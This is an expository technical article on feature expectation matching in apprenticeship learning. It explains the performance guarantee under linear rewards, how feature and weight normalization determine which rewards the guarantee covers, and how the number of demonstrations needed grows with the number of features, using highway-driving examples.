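# Performance guarantees and sample complexity of feature expectation matching

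## Linear rewards, feature expectations and the performance guarantee

Feature expectation matching is a method of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from examples of an expert doing it. The program is given the expert's behavior but not the reward, a numerical score for how well the task is going. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known, measurable properties of each situation, called features, with unknown weights. It looks for a way of acting that has the same feature totals, on average, as the expert's. Under this assumption, any such way of acting earns the same average reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

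Feature expectation matching goes back to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), which started from the difficulty of specifying a reward by hand. A highway driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice, distance from pedestrians and many other things. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive competently but would not trust themselves to specify the reward. Listing the things that matter is much easier than weighting them against each other, and showing someone how to drive is easier still. The formulation has changed little since. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) uses almost the same one for a quantum version of the algorithm, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) teaches it as textbook material. Anyone relying on the method needs to know how much reward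 the learner can lose when the match is only approximate, and how many demonstrations it takes to make that loss small.

### The decision process

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. At each time t = 0, 1, 2, … the world is in a state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the next state comes from a probability distribution that depends only on s_t and a_t. These transition probabilities are the dynamics of the process. The first state comes from a fixed starting distribution. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and π_E denotes the expert's policy. A reward function r assigns a number to every state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward at step t enters the total with the factor γ^t. The expected total is the policy's return, or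 value:

V(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t) | π ].

A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so 1/(1−γ) serves as an effective horizon, which is ten steps when γ = 0.9. Many recent papers, including *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026), drop the discount and use episodes of a fixed length H. The basic argument is the same in both versions.

For a car on a two-lane highway, the state could record each car's position and speed, and the actions could be steering and accelerating. Three features describe each state. The first is 1 if the car is in a collision, the second is 1 if it is in the right lane, and both are 0 otherwise. The third is the car's speed as a fraction of the limit. The weights (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) describe a driver who dislikes collisions and prefers the right lane and higher speeds. Abbeel and Ng built a driving simulator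 in which the car always moved at 25 metres per second, so they needed no feature for speed. Their fifteen features recorded the car's lane (counting the strips off the road on either side) and its distance from the nearest car in that lane.

### From rewards to feature expectations

In general, a feature map φ describes each state by k numbers, and a weight vector w turns them into a reward, r(s) = w·φ(s). The feature expectations of a policy are the vector

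μ(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t) | π ],

with one entry per feature. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call the name "somewhat misleading", because each entry is an expected discounted total over the whole trajectory and the name suggests an average at one moment. Putting the linear reward into the definition of the return gives

V(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t w·φ(s_t) | π ] = w·E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t) | π ] = w·μ(π).

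The middle step uses linearity of expectation. The weights are the same in every state and at every time step, so they can be moved outside the sum and the expectation. This requires no assumption about the dynamics, the number of states or the quality of the policy. Given the weights, a policy's k feature expectations determine its return, even in a process with a billion states.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and collisions do not end the trip. A patient driver stays in the right lane at half the speed limit and never hits anything, which gives μ = (0, 10, 5). A hasty driver stays in the left lane at the full limit and collides on one step in ten, which gives μ = (1, 0, 10). Under the weights (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the patient driver's return is 3 + 1 = 4 and the hasty driver's is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5.

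Features may also depend on the action, φ(s, a), which Abbeel and Ng note causes no additional difficulty. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) considers weights that change over time, with a separate weight vector for each step of the episode. A single vector of feature totals then no longer determines the return, because a learner could collect the right amount of a feature at the wrong time. The learner would have to match the expected features at each step, which amounts to working with kH features.

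### The guarantee

The imitation gap is the expert's expected return minus the learner's under the true reward, a term that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses. With μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, the identity above turns the gap into

V(π_E) − V(π) = w·(μ_E − μ(π)).

If the two feature expectation vectors are equal, the performance gap is zero for every w. The converse holds if the set of possible weights contains a small ball around zero. When the vectors differ, some w in that ball points in the direction of the expert's vector minus the learner's, and the learner does worse than the expert under that w. So when the direction of w is unknown, the learner can guarantee the expert's performance only by matching the expert's feature expectations.

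With finitely many demonstrations an exact match is out of reach, and the aim that Abbeel and Ng set is an approximate one. Fix a tolerance ε, a failure probability δ and a set W of weight vectors. The learner has to output a policy π̃ such that, with probability at least 1−δ,

w·μ(π̃) ≥ w·μ_E − ε for every w in W.

The probability mainly reflects chance in which demonstrations are sampled, because an unrepresentative sample can mislead any learner. The set W must limit the size of w, because scaling all the weights scales the gap by the same factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) describes the same aim as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the policy and an opponent chooses the w in W that makes the policy look worst compared with the expert.

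The guarantee in other work on imitation learning is usually weaker. Viano and colleagues require a gap of at most ε, with probability at least 1−δ, under only the true reward. Because the learner doesn't know which w in W is the true one, feature matching meets this requirement by finding a single policy that keeps the gap within ε for every w in W.

The inequality limits only how far the learner may fall below the expert, but the choice of W often also limits how far the learner may exceed the expert. If W contains −w whenever it contains w, as Abbeel and Ng's set does, then a policy that beats the expert by more than ε under w loses by more than ε under −w, which violates the guarantee. Syed and Schapire's main criticism of the original method was that it bounds the learner's performance relative to the expert's from above as well as from below.

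The guarantee also applies only to averages. Suppose an expert picks a lane at random at every step, while a learner tosses a coin at the start of the trip and then stays in one lane throughout. Both have an expected right-lane total of 5. If the reward is the time spent in the right lane, the learner's return is 10 on half of its trips and 0 on the other half, while the expert's stays much closer to 5. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, point out that several policies can share the same feature expectations. Matching algorithms often return mixed policies like this learner's, which draw one of several policies at the start. Where the spread of outcomes matters, one needs a stricter target, such as matching the whole return distribution, as in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*.

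### Why the weights can stay unknown

Abbeel and Ng presented their method as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the problem's central difficulty as the large set of reward functions for which the observed policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Gammelli and colleagues give the extreme case, w = 0, under which every policy is optimal.

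The two drivers are a small example of the ambiguity. Suppose theirs are the only two policies available and the patient driver is the expert.

| Weights (collision, right lane, speed) | Patient driver's return | Hasty driver's return |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 4 | 1.5 |

The patient policy is better under all three weight vectors, so an observer cannot tell whether this driver fears collisions, likes the right lane or has some mixture of motives. A learner that matches (0, 10, 5) earns the same return as the expert in every row, so it does not have to identify those motives.

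A learner that picks one plausible weight vector and optimizes a policy for it has no such protection. Suppose a third policy, a reckless driver, stays in the right lane at the full speed limit and is in a collision three steps in ten, so that μ = (3, 10, 10). Under the weights (0, 1, 0), the reckless and the patient driver tie at 10. These weights still explain the expert's behaviour, but a planner that uses them may return the reckless policy. If the true weights are (−1, 0, 0), the learner then earns −3 where the expert earns 0. Comparing feature expectations would reveal the mistake, because (3, 10, 10) is far from (0, 10, 5). This is the sense in which Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations and not on recovering the true reward.

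The expert does not have to be optimal either. Inferring weights from an expert's choices requires the expert to choose reasonably well, but the identity V(π) = w·μ(π) holds for any policy, good or bad. Abbeel and Ng suggest thinking of the expert as optimal but do not require it. The guarantee is therefore only relative to the expert's performance. If the hasty driver gives the demonstrations and the true weights are (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a perfect match earns 1.5 and has an imitation gap of zero, although a return of 4 was available. In one of Abbeel and Ng's simulator runs, the demonstrator set out to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policy closely matched this bad driving, with a collision entry of 0.133 compared with the demonstrator's 0.117.

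### What the learner has to work with

In the basic setting, the learner knows the feature map φ and the dynamics, including the starting distribution. It also has a planner that returns an optimal policy for the reward w·φ for any given w, and m demonstrations, each an independent trajectory of the expert. It doesn't know the true weights or the expert's policy, and it cannot ask the expert what to do in a new situation. Viano and colleagues use this last point to separate inverse reinforcement learning from interactive imitation, where the learner can query the expert along its own trajectories.

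Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations are sequences of states without actions, so they cannot be used for behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's actions. In *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) give the learner even less, only the expert's feature vectors. Their learner does not know the dynamics either, though it can act in the environment. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the benefit of features with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone that has learned to turn right at one junction has not learned what to do at a junction the expert never visited, whereas speed limits and stop signs mean the same thing throughout the city.

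The learner uses the demonstrations to estimate μ_E. With s_t^(i) for the state at step t of demonstration i, the estimate is the plain average

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t^(i)).

The number m counts whole trajectories, because the steps within one trajectory depend on each other. Abbeel and Ng's driving runs used a single demonstration of 1,200 steps, or two minutes of driving, so m was 1. When m is small, the estimate can be far from the true value. Suppose the learner has two demonstrations of the hasty driver, each 20 steps long, with one collision at step 3 of the first and none in the second. The collision totals are 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and 0, so the estimate is about 0.36. The true value is 1, of which 0.88 comes from the first 20 steps. Most of the error here is sampling error, and the rest comes from cutting the trajectories short.

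Throughout, k is the number of features, m the number of demonstrations, γ the discount factor, ε the tolerance and δ the failure probability. H is the episode length or, in discounted problems, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). Many authors write d for k and N for m, as Gammelli and colleagues do, and Syed and Schapire use H for the length at which they cut off a demonstration.

The guarantee can weaken for reasons other than error in the estimate μ̂_E. The learner may fail to match μ̂_E because the matching algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, because the planner is approximate, or because noise has made μ̂_E a vector that no policy can attain. If the dynamics are unknown, the learner must also estimate its own policies' feature expectations from experience. The features may also be incomplete. If a passenger hates sharp braking, features for collision, lane and speed cannot express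 that passenger's reward, and a learner that matches all three exactly can still give the passenger a worse ride than the expert would.

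## How feature and weight normalization determines which rewards are covered

The imitation gap is w·Δ, where Δ = μ_E − μ(π) is the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. Because the gap grows in proportion to the weights, any guarantee has to limit their size, usually with a weight budget, which is a bound on w in some norm. For instance, *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. Norms and feature ranges differ between papers, so two theorems that both bound the loss by ε can cover quite different sets of rewards.

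### The worst reward within a budget

Take any norm ‖·‖ on weight vectors. Its dual norm measures Δ by the largest loss that a weight vector of norm at most 1 can produce:

‖Δ‖_dual = max { w·Δ : ‖w‖ ≤ 1 }.

For any nonzero w, the vector w/‖w‖ has norm 1, so (w/‖w‖)·Δ ≤ ‖Δ‖_dual. Multiplying both sides by ‖w‖, and repeating the argument with −w, gives

|w·Δ| ≤ ‖w‖·‖Δ‖_dual.

If ‖w‖ ≤ b, the gap is therefore at most b‖Δ‖_dual. This bound is tight because the set of allowed weights is closed and bounded, so some w in it attains the maximum. Choosing the norm that limits the weights therefore also determines the distance in which the learner must match the expert. We can also start from the distance and recover the norm on the weights, since every norm on finite-dimensional vectors is the dual of its own dual.

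Nearly all of the literature uses one of three norms. The 1-norm ‖w‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the Euclidean norm ‖w‖_2 is ordinary length, and the maximum norm ‖w‖_∞ is the largest absolute value. If ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, then Σ w_iΔ_i is at most the largest |Δ_i|, so the dual is the maximum norm. Brown and Niekum describe the worst w in this case, which puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap. If ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the Euclidean norm is its own dual. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, give the worst weights, which for rewards are Δ/‖Δ‖_2. If ‖w‖_∞ ≤ 1, every feature's gap can add fully to the loss at once, so the worst loss is ‖Δ‖_1.

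Suppose the expert is the patient driver, whose discounted totals for collisions, right lane and speed are (0, 10, 5). A learner that nearly matches these totals has (0.2, 9.7, 4.4), so Δ = (−0.2, 0.3, 0.6).

| Weight budget | Worst weights (collision, right lane, speed) | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.6 |
| ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1 | (−0.29, 0.43, 0.86) | 0.7 |
| ‖w‖_∞ ≤ 1 | (−1, 1, 1) | 1.1 |

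The loss grows down the table because each budget allows all the weights that the one above it allows, and more. If the true weights are (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which satisfy all three budgets, the learner actually loses 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.31. If they are (−1, 1, 1), it loses 1.1, and the figure of 0.6 does not apply because these weights have a 1-norm of 3.

The worst-case weights in the first row describe someone who cares only about speed, but this expert drives at half the limit. Brown and Niekum object to worst-case bounds because the reward that determines the bound may be extremely unlikely given the demonstrations. They sample weight vectors in proportion to how well each explains the expert's actions, and bound a high quantile of the resulting losses. Their bound is tighter, but it requires a model of how the expert's choices depend on the reward. Feature matching doesn't require such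 a model, but its guarantee therefore also covers rewards that the demonstrations make implausible.

### The conventions in use

Abbeel and Ng let each feature range over [0,1] and assume ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, which keeps every per-step reward between −1 and 1. The distance that belongs to this budget is the maximum norm. Abbeel and Ng match in the Euclidean norm, and reach their guarantee by the chain

|w·Δ| ≤ ‖w‖_2‖Δ‖_2 ≤ ‖w‖_1‖Δ‖_2 ≤ ‖Δ‖_2.

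The second inequality is loose whenever w has more than one nonzero entry. Over the whole set of allowed weights, it gives a bound of ‖Δ‖_2 when ‖Δ‖_∞ would suffice, and ‖Δ‖_2 can be up to √k times as large. The ratio is largest when all the gaps are the same size. One of the paper's test problems is a grid world with 64 features. If a learner there differs from the expert by 0.1 on every feature, in either direction, its Euclidean distance from the expert is 0.8, but it loses at most 0.1 in value under any reward with ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1.

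A learner that passes the stricter Euclidean test gets a guarantee for every w with ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1. This set is larger than the 1-norm ball and contains, for example, the vector with a weight of 1/8 on each of the 64 features, whose 1-norm is 8. Abbeel and Ng say in a footnote that their theory uses the 1-norm while their algorithm searches for weights under the 2-norm. This has led to some confusion over what they assumed. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019), which allows any convex set of weights, cites them for the Euclidean ball used in their algorithm. Brown and Niekum cite them for the 1-norm used in their theorem, then point out that the maximum norm gives a tighter bound.

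Syed and Schapire let features range over [−1,1] and require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1. A reward is then a weighted average of the features, so it also lies between −1 and 1. The worst loss is the largest Δ_i, not the largest |Δ_i|, because a negative Δ_i means the learner has collected more of feature i than the expert, which does not count as a loss. Estimation errors can have either sign, so Syed and Schapire measure them in the maximum norm.

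Widening a feature's range also changes which rewards are covered. Suppose a designer rescales a feature φ_i from [0,1] to [−1,1] by replacing it with 2φ_i − 1. The −1 adds the same constant to every policy's return, so it cancels in Δ, but the factor of 2 doubles Δ_i. With the budget unchanged, the guarantee now covers rewards that vary twice as much with that feature.

Papers on linear MDPs, decision processes whose transition probabilities and rewards are both linear in known features, bound the norms of the whole feature and weight vectors. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* assumes ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≤ B and ‖w‖ ≤ W_max. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a per-step reward is at most B·W_max and the imitation gap is at most W_max‖Δ‖_2. Doubling all the features and halving all the weights leaves every reward unchanged, so a value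 of W_max is hard to interpret without knowing B. This matters for bounds that contain W_max alone, such as that paper's bound on the number of expert samples.

| Features | Weights | Worst loss | Largest per-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0,1]^k | ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 | ‖Δ‖_∞ | 1 |
| [0,1]^k | ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1 | ‖Δ‖_2 | √k |
| [−1,1]^k | nonnegative, sum 1 | max_i Δ_i | 1 |
| ‖φ‖_2 ≤ B | ‖w‖_2 ≤ W_max | W_max‖Δ‖_2 | B·W_max |
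| [−1,1]^k | each in [−1,1] | ‖Δ‖_1 | k |

The last row is the convention of *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, except that the paper uses separate weights for each time step. The reward column also comes from the dual norm, applied to φ(s) instead of Δ. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the fact that, under ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, the largest per-step reward is the largest maximum norm of any feature vector. Many papers separately assume that rewards lie in [0,1] or [−1,1], and the last column then overstates the rewards that can occur.

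Translating assumptions from one row to another can loosen the bound on rewards. Fitting Abbeel and Ng's assumptions into the linear-MDP row requires W_max = 1 and B = √k, because a vector of k ones has length √k. The product B·W_max then allows rewards up to √k, while the original assumptions allowed only rewards up to 1. A comparison of how two theorems depend on k has to account for this extra factor of √k.

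Some papers also multiply feature expectations by 1−γ, which turns them from discounted totals into weighted averages per step. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this throughout, and Abbeel and Ng do it in the plot that shows how fast their algorithms approach the expert. With their γ of 0.99, a distance of 0.01 on that plot is a distance of 1 in discounted totals.

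### Rescaling a feature

Multiplying each feature φ_i by a positive number λ_i and dividing its weight by λ_i leaves every product w_iφ_i unchanged, so every reward, every return and the imitation gap also stay the same. If the designer also converts the budget to the new units, the guarantee is equivalent to the original.

Changing the features while keeping the same bound on the weights changes which rewards the guarantee covers. Multiplying all the features by 10 covers rewards ten times as large, which is equivalent to requiring a tolerance of ε/10 under the old features. Multiplying only one feature by 10 changes the shape of the covered set as well as its size.

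Suppose the designer records a collision as 10 instead of 1. The learner drives as before, but Δ becomes (−2, 0.3, 0.6), and the largest losses under the three budgets rise from 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1 to 2, 2.11 and 2.9. In the original units, the budget ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 becomes |w_1|/10 + |w_2| + |w_3| ≤ 1, where w_1 is the weight on collisions. This budget covers every reward the old one did, plus rewards with severe collision penalties.

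However, a feature with the value 10 violates the rule that features lie in [0,1]. Dividing all three features by 10 restores the rule, but it returns the collision feature to its original scale and limits the lane and speed features to at most 0.1. In original units, the condition becomes |w_1| + 10|w_2| + 10|w_3| ≤ 1, so many rewards are no longer covered. The table shows how much of the budget of 1 each reward uses.

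| Weights in original units | Original features | Collision × 10 | Collision × 10, then all ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1 (covered) | 0.55 (covered) | 5.5 (not covered) |
| (−5, 0.3, 0.2) | 5.5 (not covered) | 1 (covered) | 10 (not covered) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 (covered) | 1 (covered) | 10 (not covered) |
| (−0.5, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.55 (covered) | 0.1 (covered) | 1 (covered) |

A reward outside the set still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. If it uses b times the budget, the learner loses at most bε under it, so the first reward in the last column has a guarantee of 5.5ε. Whether that guarantee is useful depends on how small ε is.

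Scaling also affects which policy a matching algorithm returns. Suppose a second learner has the totals (0.05, 9.7, 4.1), so it drives more slowly than the first and has fewer collisions. Its Δ is (−0.05, 0.3, 0.9). With the original features, the first learner is closer to the expert in all three norms. With the collision feature multiplied by 10, the second is closer in all three. In the maximum norm, for instance, its distance is 0.9 and the first learner's is 2. A designer who chooses a feature's scale implicitly assumes how large its weight might be, often without noticing.

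Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only when the designer's scaling of the features agrees with the true one. Their example has two features, each with weight √2/2, and the expert's feature totals are 0 and some positive number M. The learner matches the second total but falls ε short on the first, so it is at distance ε from the expert. But the true reward uses the features multiplied by λ_1 and λ_2. The learner's return divided by the expert's is then 1 − (λ_1/λ_2)(ε/M), which falls without limit as λ_1/λ_2 grows. With ε = 0.1, M = 10 and λ_1/λ_2 = 1,000, it is −9.

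The ratio can grow in two ways, and neither contradicts the theorem. If λ_1 grows, the true weight on the designer's first feature, λ_1√2/2, eventually exceeds any fixed budget, and the theorem does not cover such a reward. If λ_1 stays at 1 and λ_2 shrinks, the weights remain within the Euclidean budget and the learner's loss remains 0.71ε. The quotient diverges only because the expert's return goes to zero, whereas the guarantee bounds the difference between the returns. In practice, however, someone who does not know the relative scale of the features cannot tell whether the true reward is within the budget, so that part of the criticism stands.

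Neu and Szepesvári also ran an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid world, multiplying its five features by a random invertible matrix. The true reward stays linear in the transformed features, but the mean error of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm rose from 0.047 to 0.070. The error of Neu and Szepesvári's natural-gradient method stayed close to zero. This is fairly weak evidence about the guarantee, because the guarantee does not bound the error they measured, a squared difference between action probabilities, and the 0.047 figure had a deviation of 0.148.

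Even with nonnegative weights, rescaling the features can change which policies are optimal. In *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, Syed (2010) asks whether a learner would drive faster if its speed feature were in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. Under Syed and Schapire's convention, the learner maximizes its smallest margin over the expert, where the margin on feature i is −Δ_i. Syed gives an example with three features in which one mixed policy has margins (a, a, a) and another has (a, a, 2a), where a > 0. Both policies are optimal because the smallest margin is a in each case. Multiplying the first two features by 1.6, roughly the number of kilometres in a mile, changes the margins to (1.6a, 1.6a, a) and (1.6a, 1.6a, 2a), so only the second policy remains optimal.

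Among policies with the same smallest margin, a stricter tie-breaking rule chooses the one with the largest second-smallest margin, and so on if ties remain. This rule would have picked the second policy from the start. Syed proves that a policy chosen this way stays optimal under a change of units, provided that the same change applies to every feature tied at the smallest margin and the margins on the other features remain larger. Changing the units for speed alone may not meet these conditions.

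### Unknown signs and negated features

With nonnegative weights, a state that scores at least as high as another on every feature has at least as high a reward. The designer therefore has to know whether more of each feature is good or bad, and reverse the bad ones. Syed and Schapire did this in their driving simulator. Their collision feature is 0 when the car touches another car and 1/2 otherwise, and their off-road feature is 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise.

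Knowing that the weights are nonnegative rules out many rewards. The weight vectors with ‖w‖_1 = 1 form a surface with 2^k faces, one for each combination of signs, and the nonnegative vectors make up just one of them, or one in eight for three features. In return for covering fewer rewards, the learner doesn't have to match the expert on features where it can do better.

The guarantee can be worthless if the designer assumes the wrong sign for a weight. Suppose the designer assumes speed is good, and the learner collects (0, 10, 7) where the patient expert collects (0, 10, 5). The learner does at least as well as the expert under every nonnegative weight vector. But if the passenger dislikes speed and the true weights are (0, 0, −1), the learner earns −7 and the expert −5.

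When the signs are unknown, Syed and Schapire replace the features (f_1, …, f_k) by

(f_1, …, f_k, −f_1, …, −f_k, 0),

which makes 2k+1 features. Any w with ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 then has an equivalent among the nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Each positive w_i goes on f_i, the size of each negative w_i goes on −f_i, and the remaining 1 − ‖w‖_1 goes on the zero feature. For the driver with weights (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the seven new weights are (0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). Conversely, subtracting the weights on the negated copies from those on the originals always gives a vector with 1-norm at most 1. The two sets of rewards are identical, and the worst loss is once more ‖Δ‖_∞, because the largest of all the Δ_i and −Δ_i is the largest |Δ_i|.

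The zero feature is convenient but unnecessary, because equal weights on f_i and −f_i cancel and can use up the rest of the budget. Syed's thesis leaves it out. Syed also negates only the features whose signs are in doubt. For example, if collisions are known to be bad and speed is known to be good, but it is unknown whether the passenger likes the right lane, four features are enough: minus collision, right lane, minus right lane, and speed.

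Doubling the number of features requires few extra demonstrations under this convention, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of k. The larger drawback is that the covered set again contains −w for every w, so the learner has to imitate the expert. Syed proves that if a feature and its negation are both present, an optimal policy must exactly match the expert's total for that feature.

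A designer who has a single feature of known sign already knows the reward up to scale and needs no expert. At the other extreme, Syed considers one indicator feature for each state together with its negation. Every reward function is then proportional to one in the covered set, and the learner has to match how often the expert visits each state. But a reward of 1 in each of 100 states has a 1-norm of 100, so a guarantee of ε for the covered set becomes only 100ε for this reward. The constraint ‖w‖_∞ ≤ 1 would cover all rewards between −1 and 1 without rescaling, but the learner would then have to keep the sum of the absolute differences in visit frequency over all states below ε, not just the largest difference.

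Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, drop the limit on the reward altogether. They show that the learner then has to exactly match the expert's occupancy measure, the frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. With finitely many demonstrations, such a learner could never visit a state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, even if the expert sometimes does. They conclude that exact matching is not useful in large environments, and return to restricting the set of rewards or penalizing them.

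## How the number of demonstrations depends on the number of features

The learner never sees the expert's feature expectations μ_E, only the average μ̂_E over m demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng proved the first bound on how large m has to be. With features in [0,1] and ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, their learner comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1−δ if

m ≥ (2k/(ε(1−γ))²) log(2k/δ),

where log is the natural logarithm. This grows slightly faster than k. At δ = 0.05, a designer who goes from 64 features to 640 needs almost thirteen times as many demonstrations. Later work brought the dependence down to log k, and under a different assumption on the features k drops out completely. Most of the difference comes from the norm in which the learner measures its distance from the expert, and very little from the probability theory.

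### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Start with a single feature i. In each demonstration its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The totals from different demonstrations are independent, they all have mean μ_i, and the estimate μ̂_i is their average. Hoeffding's inequality says that an average of m independent numbers, each from an interval of width b, misses its mean by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2mt²/b²). Here b = 1/(1−γ), so

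P(|μ̂_i − μ_i| > t) ≤ 2exp(−2mt²(1−γ)²).

The steps within one demonstration may depend on each other in any way, because the inequality uses only the totals.

Suppose γ = 0.9, so that each total lies between 0 and 10, and the learner has 300 demonstrations. The chance that the right-lane total is off by more than 1 is at most 2e⁻⁶, or about 0.5%.

For k features, the union bound says that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances:

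P(‖μ̂_E − μ_E‖_∞ > t) ≤ 2k exp(−2mt²(1−γ)²).

This holds even if the features are strongly correlated. With three features and 300 demonstrations, the chance that any total is off by more than 1 is at most 1.5%. With 64 features, this bound rises to 32%, but another 100 demonstrations lower it to about 4%. The bound grows linearly with the number of features k but shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations m, so m only has to grow with log k.

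The factor 2k is also the number of corners of the set of weights with ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1. At each corner, w puts a weight of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. An estimation error e = μ̂_E − μ_E changes the apparent return by w·e, which is largest at one of these corners, so the union bound adds up one failure probability for each corner. The same argument works for any finite list of rewards. If the designer could narrow the true reward down to N candidates with values in [0,1], the number of demonstrations needed would grow with log N, however many features those rewards use.

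### How the Euclidean norm brings in the factor k

Abbeel and Ng's algorithms measure distance in the Euclidean norm. They stop when the learner's feature expectations are within ε/2 of μ̂_E, which leaves ε/2 for the estimation error. Since the union bound controls only the largest error on any one feature, Abbeel and Ng use the inequality ‖x‖_2 ≤ √k‖x‖_∞. To be sure that the Euclidean error is at most ε/2, they require every single feature to be accurate to within t = ε/(2√k). The failure probability is then at most

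2k exp(−2m(ε(1−γ)/(2√k))²) = 2k exp(−mε²(1−γ)²/(2k)).

Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives their bound. The learner's feature expectations are within ε/2 of μ̂_E, which is within ε/2 of μ_E, so they are within ε of μ_E by the triangle inequality, which completes the proof.

The k in front of the logarithm therefore comes entirely from the √k in t. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and k = 64, each total has to be accurate to within 0.0625, whereas 0.5 would be enough without the conversion. Since m grows as 1/t², this eightfold increase in precision requires 64 times as many demonstrations.

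The conversion is loosest when one feature has most of the error. But in general, a learner that needs Euclidean accuracy can't avoid a factor of k. Suppose that a separate coin toss at the start of each trip fixes each of the k features at 0 or 1 for the whole trip. Each estimated total then has a standard deviation of 1/(2(1−γ)√m), and the squared errors add up across features, so the Euclidean error is typically about √k/(2(1−γ)√m). Reducing this to ε/2 takes k/(ε(1−γ))² demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's bound is larger by a factor of 2log(2k/δ), which is about sixteen for 64 features and δ = 0.05.

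Fifteen years later, *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* used the same conversion. Its bound on the number of demonstrations is 2k ln(2k/δ)/ε_m², where ε_m is the part of the tolerance reserved for estimation error.

### Matching in the maximum norm

Under Abbeel and Ng's own weight budget, ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, matching in the maximum norm is enough. If the learner is within ε/2 of μ̂_E in the maximum norm, then μ̂_E also has to be within only ε/2 of μ_E in that norm. With t = ε/2 the union bound gives

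m ≥ (2/(ε(1−γ))²) log(2k/δ),

which is smaller than Abbeel and Ng's bound by a factor of exactly k.

Syed and Schapire were the first to publish a bound of this kind. Theirs is

m ≥ (2/(ε′(1−γ))²) ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is ε/3 if planning is exact, the demonstrations are complete and the reward is exactly linear. The two formulas look alike, but the 2 has a different origin in each. Syed and Schapire's features range over [−1,1], which doubles the width in Hoeffding's inequality and quadruples the number of demonstrations. On the other hand, they allow an estimation error of the full ε′. In terms of ε, their bound is 18/(ε(1−γ))² times the logarithm. For features in [0,1], the same split of the tolerance into thirds would need only 4.5/(ε(1−γ))².

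Allowing weights of unknown sign does not increase the number of demonstrations needed. The error on −φ_i is the error on φ_i with the opposite sign, so the union bound still has to cover only k features. Applying Syed and Schapire's theorem mechanically, with the negated copies included, would unnecessarily replace k by 2k+1.

Later papers also use the logarithmic bound. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) replaces discounted totals with long-run averages and requires 18 log(2k/δ)/ε² samples, with the constant 18 unchanged. Each sample is a single state drawn from the expert's long-run distribution, so 1−γ does not appear. But drawing one exactly takes many queries to the expert, in proportion to the number of states times the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to matter. *Imitation Learning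 in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) requires 2log(2d/δ)/ε² expert trajectories, where d is the number of features. This agrees with Syed and Schapire's formula if ε is the error in per-step averages.

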